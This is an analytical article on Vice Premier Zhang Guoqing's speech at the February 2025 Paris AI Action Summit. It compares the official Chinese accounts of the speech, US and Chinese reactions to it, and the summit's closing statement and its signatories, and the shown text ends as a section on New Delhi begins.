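# Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing's speech at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

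## What Zhang Guoqing said in Paris, and how we know

On 10 February 2025 Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier of China, addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative. France and India co-chaired the two-day meeting on artificial intelligence. Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, safeguard security and share achievements in the field. The next day China and around 60 other countries signed the summit's closing statement, as Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported, but the United States and Britain did not.

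We know of no transcript or recording of the speech. What we know of it comes from a handful of short official summaries by Chinese state media and the foreign ministry, which paraphrase selected parts. The fullest, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, is a few paragraphs long.

### Why a vice premier went to Paris

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain held the first, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul in 2024. France widened the agenda. *法国人工智能行动峰会前瞻* (2025), a preview from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The wider agenda suited China, which gives development and security equal weight in its statements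 on AI.

China had in effect accepted the invitation in May 2024, when Xi visited France and the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in which China said it was willing to take part in the summit. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, gave the declaration as the reason for Zhang's trip at a briefing that the ministry published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*. Lin also said the trip was meant to advance the UN Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

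On 4 February, *Fortune* (2025) listed another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, among the most prominent guests. Three days later, the ministry named Zhang and did not mention Ding. Ding outranks Zhang. Both belong to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, but Ding also sits on its much smaller and more senior Standing Committee, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) confirms.

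Even so, this was a step up from Bletchley. A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation there, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), and did not have the title of special representative. A special representative acts in the president's name and so ranks above an ordinary head of delegation.

Zhang oversees industry, information technology and work safety for the State Council, China's cabinet. Geopolitechs lists several factory tours on which he pressed for AI in manufacturing. In Anhui province in April 2024, he visited a robot maker, a car maker and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, and urged officials to get AI into the country's main industrial supply chains. China sent the person responsible for getting AI into factories to Paris, rather than a diplomat or a science official,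 though his work-safety role also requires him to think about accidents.

The visit also came at a good moment for Chinese AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *China pursues AI development benefiting all*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Cao (2025) said the model cost a fraction as much to build as similar models and needed fewer chips. Dang's South China Morning Post article, *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, presented the trip in the context of a small Chinese firm disrupting the global AI race.

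Zhang met French President Emmanuel Macron on the same Monday. According to Xinhua, Zhang passed on Xi's greetings and spoke of developing relations "over the next 60 years", a reference to the sixtieth anniversary of diplomatic ties in 2024. In Xinhua's Chinese paraphrase, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said that France upheld its strategic autonomy (its freedom to set policy without following an ally) and wanted more dialogue with China.

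### The speech, point by point

Xinhua's summary consists almost entirely of set phrases. Chinese officials use these phrases with some care, and each one refers to an existing policy, so most of the speech's content is in those policies.

Zhang said AI had become "an important driving force" in a new round of technological revolution and industrial change. Xi had used nearly the same sentence on 20 June 2024 in a letter to an industry expo, which China Daily's *每日一词* (2025), a bilingual vocabulary column, reprinted in its entry on the summit. Xi then wrote about merging AI with the "real economy" and about "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. The phrase therefore presents AI first of all as a means of industrial upgrading, and Zhang addressed risk elsewhere.

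Zhang then said that China had always taken part in global cooperation and governance on AI with a "highly responsible attitude". Lin Jian had made the same claim before the trip, referring to China's responsible attitude "as a major country". In Chinese diplomacy, a responsible major country is one that works through international institutions and helps poorer states. China also uses the description to answer governments that regard it as a danger. Xinhua does not report Zhang citing any law, safety test or new commitment to support the claim.

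Zhang then cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi announced in October 2023, and said it had contributed "China's solution" and "China's wisdom". Officials use these phrases to present a Chinese policy as something other countries might adopt, and to imply that the rules need not all come from the West.

The detail is in the Initiative, which China (2025) submitted again to a United Nations science and technology panel in November of that year. Its preamble gives development and security equal emphasis, and eleven principles follow. Several would look familiar in a European or American document. Under these principles, AI should serve human wellbeing, and governments should protect privacy, prevent discrimination, set up ethical review, test AI systems and sort them by level of risk. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict,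 so that AI "always remains under human control".

Other principles are more distinctively Chinese. Anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", so a one-party state has the same claim as a democracy. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and the breaking up of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the obvious target. China also asks for a larger voice for developing countries and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

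With that text in hand, the four things Zhang asked of the international community are easier to place:

- *Develop AI for good.* In the Initiative this covers respect for international law, a list of common human values, and joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised crime. It also covers military AI, where major powers above all should be "prudent and responsible".
- *Deepen innovative cooperation.* This one is vague. The foreign ministry's English has "cooperation on innovation", which is probably a better rendering and suggests joint research and open markets for technology more than new forms of diplomacy.
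- *Strengthen inclusiveness and benefits.* Here inclusiveness is mainly about countries. Poorer states should get access to AI, and help with the skills and computing power to use it, which diplomats call capacity-building.
- *Improve global governance.* For China this means wide participation, decisions by consensus and a central place for the UN.

China offered to work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements, and so "jointly build a community with a shared future for mankind". The last phrase is Xi's name for the world order China says it wants, in which states with different political systems cooperate as equals and do not form blocs against one another. It appears in Chinese speeches on almost any subject, and the Initiative's preamble gives it as the goal AI governance should serve, so Zhang almost had to include it in Paris.

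"Share achievements" is the most concrete part of the sentence, but it doesn't specify what China would share, with whom or on what terms. The nearest match in the Initiative is the clause "share AI knowledge" in the official English. The Chinese is 共享人工智能知识成果, where the last two characters mean results or achievements. Zhang may well have been echoing that clause, or he may have meant only that everyone should enjoy the benefits of AI, which commits China to much less.

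### Where the versions differ

Three other Chinese accounts of the speech exist in English. One is *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave another at a briefing two days after the speech (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*). The third is in Cao's China Daily article. All three mention the community with a shared future, cooperation, inclusiveness and governance, but they differ on the rest.

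| Account | Call for "AI for good" | Offer to share achievements | Invitation to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Yes | Yes | Global Developer Conference, Shanghai, 21–23 February 2025 |
| CGTN | No | No | 2025 World AI Conference, Shanghai |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes | No | None |
| Cao | Yes | Yes | None |

The speech's best-known line, the offer to share achievements, appears in almost identical wording in Cao, Xinhua and RTHK's short report, so all three probably go back to one Xinhua text. Nothing suggests that Xinhua made the offer up. But the foreign ministry and CGTN both left it out, which is odd if it was meant as the main message.

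The two invitations are harder to reconcile. Xinhua reported that Zhang invited developer communities from around the world to an event for programmers less than two weeks away. CGTN reported that he welcomed "all parties" to the World AI Conference, the annual Shanghai gathering that China also uses for diplomacy on AI governance. Zhang could have issued both invitations, with each outlet reporting only one. Or CGTN could have taken the invitation from the ministry, since Lin Jian had invited countries to the World AI Conference on 7 February. The difference matters somewhat because the invitation to developers is about building things together, while an appeal to governments is about rules.

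Xinhua probably published a Chinese report of the Paris speech, which would help, but none has come to light. Xinhua's English reports can leave out parts of a speech that its Chinese reports include, as happened in July 2026, when Zhang opened a ministerial meeting on digital technology and AI in Chengdu for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Xinhua's Chinese report, *张国清出席2026年亚太经合组织数字和人工智能部长会议开幕式并致辞* (2026), groups his promises under four slogans: innovation, openness and mutual gain, shared benefit, and AI for good. Its English report, *China stands ready to deepen digital, AI practical cooperation with all parties* (2026), keeps most of the promises but omits a quotation from Xi and every slogan except innovation. If Xinhua's English editors treated the Paris speech the same way, the record is missing phrases that Zhang used.

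It is also unclear on which occasion Zhang gave the speech. Xinhua puts it at the summit on Monday, while the leaders' formal talks took place on Tuesday, according to Newsgd's *World leaders seek common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025). Zhang also spoke on Monday evening at Macron's dinner in the Élysée Palace, as Worldcrunch reported, and the official summaries do not make clear whether they describe those remarks or a separate address earlier in the day. One second-hand account of what he said at the dinner comes from outside official Chinese sources. Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner* relays a Telegraph report, which cited a journalist in the room, that Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". None of the four Chinese accounts of the speech mentions trade or includes praise for the UN. Either the summaries leave out these remarks, or Zhang spoke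 twice and they cover only the other speech.

### "Open development" and open source

Some descriptions of the speech call it an offer of "open development", which the reported words partly support. Zhang spoke of working with other countries, sharing achievements and inclusiveness, and Xinhua reported that he invited the world's developers to Shanghai. These remarks suggest openness in a loose sense, but none of the four accounts of what he said includes the word "open" or the term "open source" (publishing software for anyone to use and change).

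The association between the speech and open source has other origins. Fortune (2025) wrote on 11 February that China was promoting open-source AI abroad and mentioned Zhang's appearance alongside this, without quoting him on it. Cao similarly discussed DeepSeek alongside Zhang's appearance. When a reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 12 February about American criticism of China, Guo answered that China advocates that AI technologies "should be open-sourced". This was his own reply, separate from his summary of Zhang's address. DeepSeek's success had made open source the most visible thing about Chinese AI that month, which is probably why readers connected it with the speech.

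Open source was Chinese policy at the time. In the Initiative, China calls on countries to make AI technologies available "under open-source terms", and Zhang endorsed the Initiative in Paris, so he endorsed the clause indirectly. In Chengdu in 2026 he explicitly promised to promote "open-source and open cooperation in technology", and Xinhua's English editors kept that line while cutting the slogans around it. This makes it somewhat less likely that they would have cut an open-source pledge from the Paris speech, though one comparison is weak evidence. On the available evidence, "shared development" fairly describes what Zhang offered in Paris, and "open development" is someone else's interpretation.

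## How China, the United States and outside observers read the speech

Zhang's reported words were so general that most people judged the speech by its context. Chinese officials and state media contrasted it with American conduct. The US vice president, JD Vance, spoke the next morning and warned other countries against the sort of partnership Zhang had offered. Analysts mostly discussed Zhang's rank. One member of the summit's steering committee was alarmed by how little other governments said about safety.

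### China's case: opening access

The Chinese reading starts from a complaint, shared by many governments, that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's advanced AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the summit of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", as Cao reported in China Daily. In the Chinese view, a responsible power includes the have-nots. Lin Jian had described Zhang's trip similarly on 7 February, telling reporters that China wanted a framework for governing AI "based on broad consensus", according to the record from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

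Cao offers two pieces of evidence that China is sincere. One is the UN's first resolution on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with China leading the effort and more than 140 countries in support. The other is DeepSeek, whose cheap model lowered the cost of entry for everyone else. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called the company an example of China supplying "global public goods". Yasir Habib Khan, who runs a research institute in Pakistan, said China's insistence on national sovereignty lets emerging economies keep control of their own data and technology, an argument that probably carries more weight in poorer countries.

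Cao quotes no critics in the article and describes the American position loosely. Citing unnamed media reports, Cao writes that Vance said access to American technology would not be open to all. Vance actually told the audience that America wanted to "partner with all of you", and he proposed shutting out only adversaries.

On 12 February a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry about Vance's remarks on authoritarian governments. Guo endorsed open source and said that China took AI safety and security seriously and had helped developing countries. He added that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the idea of national security too far, and politicising trade and technology. Another ministry briefing record shows that he had used almost exactly the same words on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, in answer to a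 question about DeepSeek. The reply fairly summarises China's grievance with American technology policy, but it doesn't address Vance's specific charges that authoritarian governments use AI to control their citizens and subsidise cheap technology for export.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London now at Tsinghua University, made the Chinese case better than the serving officials did. She spoke in Paris on 10 February at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. She argued that open-source AI, despite its risks, helps people find safety flaws and fix them in time, and that the secrecy of some large companies' models was more worrying, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In this argument, openness improves safety as well as helping poorer countries.

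Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, was on the same panel and disagreed. He said open source also left the technology wide open to criminals, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. He conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. CISS and the BBC both record the objection and the concession, so this part of the exchange is fairly well established.

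Fu and Bengio could both be right, since the same access helps researchers find flaws and criminals exploit them. Much then depends on whether anyone can fix the flaws researchers find. The owner of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but the developer of a published model can't recall the flawed copies people have already downloaded. Fu doesn't address this in either account.

Fu also argued that rivalry between countries makes AI harder to control. She described three levels of concern about AI safety: how people use AI, the development of the technology itself, and geopolitical interference. She put American efforts to block China's technological progress in the third, because they damage the cooperation needed to control AI. If countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This is the most serious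 version of the Chinese case, because it appeals to everyone's interest and doesn't depend on China being generous. It also suits China, which wants the American restrictions lifted anyway. Fu did not expect much to come of it. She told the panel that many people were pessimistic about American and Chinese collaboration on AI, according to Zhao's South China Morning Post article, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*.

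Fu spoke more frankly than any official about conditions in China. "The Chinese move faster", she said in the BBC's account, "but it's full of problems." The CISS version is milder, saying that risks and challenges "have emerged simultaneously" with the spread of AI. She no longer holds office, so her remarks don't commit the government to anything, but they show how a well-connected Chinese expert defends the policy.

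### Washington's case: regulation, dependence and theft

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He addressed most of the rest to the Europeans and spent less than two minutes on authoritarian partners.

US Vice President JD Vance argued against heavy regulation in his own speech at the summit. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if companies were free to take risks. He argued that rules fall hardest on small firms, citing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said it leaves them with endless legal costs or the threat of massive fines, so some simply block European users. He was suspicious of big companies that ask for safety rules, since they already lead the market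 and the rules may protect them from competitors. He also objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which in his view makes American platforms police opinions that governments dislike.

Vance asked for international regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether. But this part of his argument would count against Zhang's call for stronger global governance no matter who had made that call. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the speech as the most forceful she had heard from a national leader on AI's present opportunities, according to the Times of London article *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*.

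Vance said that hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech. He added that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and work with allies to keep adversaries from catching up. He also warned other countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, citing the Silicon Valley saying "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product." Everyone knew the subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment these regimes export, he said, but partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that sought to seize its information infrastructure.

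Vance named neither China nor DeepSeek, as CBS News noted in *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*, but there was little doubt that he meant China. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, a set of notes by reporters travelling with Vance, recorded "several warnings to China, without naming China". Still, Vance's speech answered Zhang only by implication, and no American official seems to have commented directly on Zhang's address. Worldcrunch read the warning as a reply to Macron, who had said on Monday that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China.

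The argument about dependence works well for network equipment, which the supplier services for years. It also works for DeepSeek's chatbot app, which by then faced investigations and some bans over privacy and security, according to an Associated Press story in Macau Daily Times, *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025). The argument is weaker for an open-weight model. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can run one on its own machines without sending data to China, though it would still rely on the Chinese developer for the next version.

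The same story reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused DeepSeek of training its model on stolen OpenAI data. If Sacks was right, some of the achievements that Zhang offered to share on China's behalf were American.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, pointed to a gap in the American position as well. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Journal, that out-innovating everyone would not be enough to make American leadership last, and that without norms, support and real relationships with partner countries it was "a hollow promise". Vance had told other governments what they would lose by choosing China, but he said less about what America offered them beyond the best technology and an invitation to copy its light regulation.

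### The dinner at the Élysée

Vance and Zhang both attended Macron's dinner on 10 February, and Vance left around the time Zhang spoke. Reports disagree about the order of events, and therefore about why Vance left.

- Harici has Vance leaving once Zhang began the remarks on trade and the UN. It also credits Dominique Seux, the only French journalist in the room, with the view that Vance heard the remarks as "pure anti-Trumpism".
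- Worldcrunch has Vance standing up and walking out just before Zhang took the floor.
- The Times article has him walking out "in protest at comments by China", without saying which comments.

If Worldcrunch is right, Vance can't have been reacting to anything Zhang said that evening, although he could have been avoiding it. Harici's account is the most detailed but is second-hand, and Seux's phrase is a guess about what Vance was thinking. Vance gave no sign of a quarrel. He opened his speech the next morning by thanking Macron for a "lovely dinner", and joked that he had turned down an invitation to speak at it because he was there for the company and the free wine. According to pool reports, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called the dinner "a very good get together" in front of reporters that afternoon, and Vance agreed that it was "very nice". Such politeness is weak evidence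 either way, so the safest conclusion is that Vance left early for unknown reasons.

If Harici reported the remarks accurately, they were ordinary Chinese diplomacy at an awkward moment. At the foreign ministry's briefing that same day, reporters asked about new Chinese tariffs on American goods and Trump's plan for a 25 percent tariff on steel and aluminium. Guo replied that trade wars have no winners. Praising trade and the UN at dinner that night therefore amounted to criticising Trump, even without naming him. The summaries of the summit speech contain nothing so pointed.

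### What his rank was worth

Several observers thought China's choice of Zhang as speaker mattered more than what he said. Nick Reiners, who follows technology for the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that China had sent only a vice minister to Bletchley. He told the Associated Press, in the story carried by Macau Daily Times, that the change showed Xi wanted China to play a bigger part in governing AI as Trump pulled back. In its report from the summit, the Associated Press (2025) also treated Zhang's presence as a sign that Beijing meant to shape global AI standards.

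Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that took part in the summit, also saw Zhang's rank as significant. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March, called the choice of Zhang "a significant elevation in diplomatic engagement". It was less positive about the outcome, saying that Paris had promoted development and cooperation but had produced no concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

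An envoy's rank is decent evidence, because senior officials' time is scarce. But Reiners spoke before Zhang's speech, so he based his reading entirely on the choice of envoy. China may also have sent a vice premier partly as a courtesy to France, after the joint declaration of 2024.

Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the presence of someone as senior as Zhang as the most notable thing about the Chinese side. The government delegation nevertheless "remained quite low-key" and made no conspicuous bid to take over leadership from the Americans.

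Chinese attendees whom the author heard or spoke to gave a gloomier and more defensive picture than China Daily did. Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of them because they had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. A few saw an opening for China to work with Europe, but most doubted it because the two sides differ so much in ideology and policy. In the longer term, some Chinese experts worried that if Western governments kept China out of their network of AI safety institutes, China might build a rival system with its own standards, and AI governance would split into blocs as internet governance had.

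### Safety, and a comparison with Davos

Politico reported that Givens, who had been on the summit's steering committee, found it "stunning" that it had fallen to the Chinese to talk about safe and reliable AI. It printed this directly after Xinhua's line about Zhang's willingness to "safeguard security". Givens was complaining about the United States, whose vice president had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". As a description of the summit, the remark is exaggerated, because Bengio was in Paris with his safety report, and Britain's technology secretary said that week that his government would go ahead with mandatory safety testing.

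This reading may also give Zhang too much credit. Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, so Xinhua's "security" could mean anything from preventing accidents to protecting the state. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, Mark Scott (2025), an analyst at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, argued that competition now guided lawmakers everywhere and that China's leaders were among those "squarely focused on harnessing AI for domestic growth". The Chinese attendees in Geopolitechs' account also thought that the debate on safety might be cooling off. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, shared the worry about safety but would hardly have wanted China to take the lead on it. In the Times article, he called the summit a "missed opportunity", both to prepare for AI's dangers and to make sure that democracies controlled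 the technology.

Ding Xuexiang, the more senior vice premier, had spoken much more plainly about AI's dangers three weeks earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He said that if countries fell into "disorderly competition" over AI, it would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't dare to accelerate without working brakes. He wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance because of its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, and said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

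Concordia AI's analysts took this seriously. They wrote that nobody at that level had applied either phrase to international AI competition before, and that officials' earlier mentions of gray rhinos in finance had tended to come with government action. Zhang's speech looks empty by comparison, because none of the summaries has him naming a specific risk, whether from an arms race, misuse or loss of control.

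The comparison is a little unfair to Zhang, though, because Ding gave his warning in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). Ding's prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), had no such warning. In it he mentioned AI as one of several flourishing technologies, said that the gap between rich and poor countries was still widening, and called for helping developing countries build AI infrastructure. Next to that text, Zhang's address looks normal. Chinese leaders seem to save their vivid language about AI for less scripted moments, and nobody has reported Zhang taking questions in Paris. His silence about particular dangers is therefore poor evidence that Beijing had dropped Ding's concern in three weeks.

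The speech alone cannot settle two disagreements. The first is about what China's signature on the summit statement shows. Guo said it showed China's "positive attitude" to developing and governing AI. A sceptic would answer that signing a non-binding statement would not bind China to anything, so it matters whether it contained anything China did not already want. The second is about whether China's offers would lead to shared achievements, as Zhang promised, or to dependence, as Vance predicted. Judging that requires evidence of what China went on to do, and on what terms.

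## What China's signature on the summit statement shows

The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs, and a government could sign it without changing anything it was doing. The European Commission had told EU governments in November 2024 that any summit statement would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). A footnote in the French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), limits the text to civil uses of AI, which excludes weapons and military intelligence.

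### What the signatories agreed to

The core of the statement is a list of six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- uses of AI that are good for jobs and growth;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- closer international coordination on governance.

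The largest of the statement's joint projects is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, computing power, training and funding. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, says the signatories agreed to launch it, but the statement credits only the platform's "founding members". China is not one of the nine founding members the Élysée names, which are France, India, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile. Signing the statement did not oblige anyone to join later. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that Italy voted for the EU's endorsement but said it had too little detail to decide about the platform. The other projects are an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

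Three sentences of the statement deal with trust and safety. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention losing control of advanced AI. Information integrity usually means protection against disinformation, so a government that censors its media could easily make that promise. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text was too vague.

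### Setting it beside the speech

The statement and Zhang's reported speech take similar positions on development. The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which is what Zhang meant by inclusiveness. They put reducing digital divides first among their priorities. They also reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Both come from the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the foreign ministry had given as one purpose of Zhang's trip.

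China also benefited from the statement's mention of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the last paragraph, the roughly sixty signatories "look forward to" the conference as a milestone, along with a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the UN's AI for Good conference. CGTN reported that Zhang invited everyone to the Shanghai conference.

The statement gives the UN a less central place than China would like. The signatories acknowledge a long list of existing work on AI governance, including that of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Of these, China belongs only to the G20. The list also includes the African Union's AI strategy but not China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The signatories come closest to recognizing China's work with a general mention of UN General Assembly resolutions, which covers the one on capacity-building that China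 led in 2024. They also want "multistakeholder" talks, in which companies and campaign groups take part alongside governments.

Human rights, gender equality, transparency and market concentration appear in the statement but not in any summary of the speech. The last two would have been easy for Beijing to accept, because the Initiative already calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and opposes "technological monopolies". The companies that dominate AI are also mostly American, which gave China another reason to oppose market concentration.

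Human rights and gender equality are less natural subjects for China to endorse. The signatories call for an approach to AI that is "human rights based", and they list human rights law and gender equality among the questions for a "global reflection" on governance. Agreeing to a reflection is a mild commitment, and China has long argued that economic development is itself a human right. Still, China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated the phrase about human rights in the second paragraph of *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025).

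The same report left out market concentration and listed only five of the six priorities, omitting international coordination on governance, the one closest to what Zhang had asked for. Beijing would have had no reason to suppress that priority, so omissions in Xinhua's English summaries are probably not significant.

### Who wrote it, and when

None of the overlap came from Zhang's speech on 10 February, because the text was nearly finished by then. The Commission showed drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February. The approval vote opened the next day with the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and every EU government had voted yes by the evening of 6 February.

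The wording changed slightly after that. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, has a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". By the 11th the drafters had replaced it with a vaguer one that notes discussions in international forums. They had also added the names of the platform's founders and a footnote linking the multistakeholder talks to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003. None of these changes reflects anything in the reported speech.

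Chinese diplomats may well have influenced the text earlier. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, a working group on governance that they co-chaired met for seven months before the summit and included 29 states, as well as companies, international organisations and civil society groups. Singh and Verdier don't name the states. The strongest hint of Chinese influence is the mention of the World AI Conference, which was already in the 7 February version and which China had more reason than anyone to want included.

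Reports also differ on how many signed. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the Élysée's French version has the same sixty names. The Élysée's English version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), carries the same date but has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and Givens's Center for Democracy and Technology. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency had said more countries might still sign, so the lists may have been compiled at different times. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* said around a hundred countries backed the statement, a figure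 that seems to count those that attended rather than those that signed. China is on all three lists.

### Why Britain and the United States stayed out

On the day Britain declined to sign the declaration, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. When a member of the House of Lords later asked again for the reasons, the minister who replied, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in nearly the same words in a letter of 24 July and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

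Britain's complaint that the statement is vague is fair. Its complaint about national security is harder to assess, because the statement covers only civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of those summits. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, nevertheless welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

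The United States published no reasons for declining to sign, as Agence Europe noted. Most people inferred them from Vance's speech the same day, which attacked heavy regulation, but that can't be the whole explanation because the statement doesn't require anyone to regulate anything. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Worldcrunch also thought the vocabulary was out of step with the Trump administration, but thought the deeper objection was a difference in worldview. Both accounts are plausible and fit a text with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, though neither is based on an on-the-record statement by an American official.

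### Commitment or courtesy

The statement's text mostly supports the sceptic's view that signing required nothing of China, rather than Guo Jiakun's view that it showed a positive attitude. Its firmest promise, to set up the UN dialogue and the scientific panel, repeated one that China and other UN members had already made in the Global Digital Compact. The main new project belonged to other countries. Some of the Europeans who signed were unenthusiastic too, and officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits because this one had produced so little.

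But China made some concessions by signing. The statement praises the work of Western groups, calls for AI based on human rights and ignores China's own Initiative. China could have refused to sign over any of these, as the United States apparently did over wording it disliked. Its decision to sign anyway suggests that Beijing cared more about being in the majority than about the details. The signature is better evidence of how China conducts diplomacy than of how it will treat AI. The American refusal then made the signature more valuable, and Xinhua made a point of mentioning that refusal in its report of the signing.

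China's record at the other summits in the series helps to show how much weight a signature can bear.

| Summit | Signatories | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

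At Bletchley, China signed a declaration, mainly about safety, in which governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. That was more awkward for China to endorse than anything in the Paris statement, which was mostly about development. The United States and Britain also signed at Bletchley, but unlike China, they did not sign in Paris. China did not sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but only a small and mostly Western group did, and China may not have had the chance.

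### New Delhi, a year later

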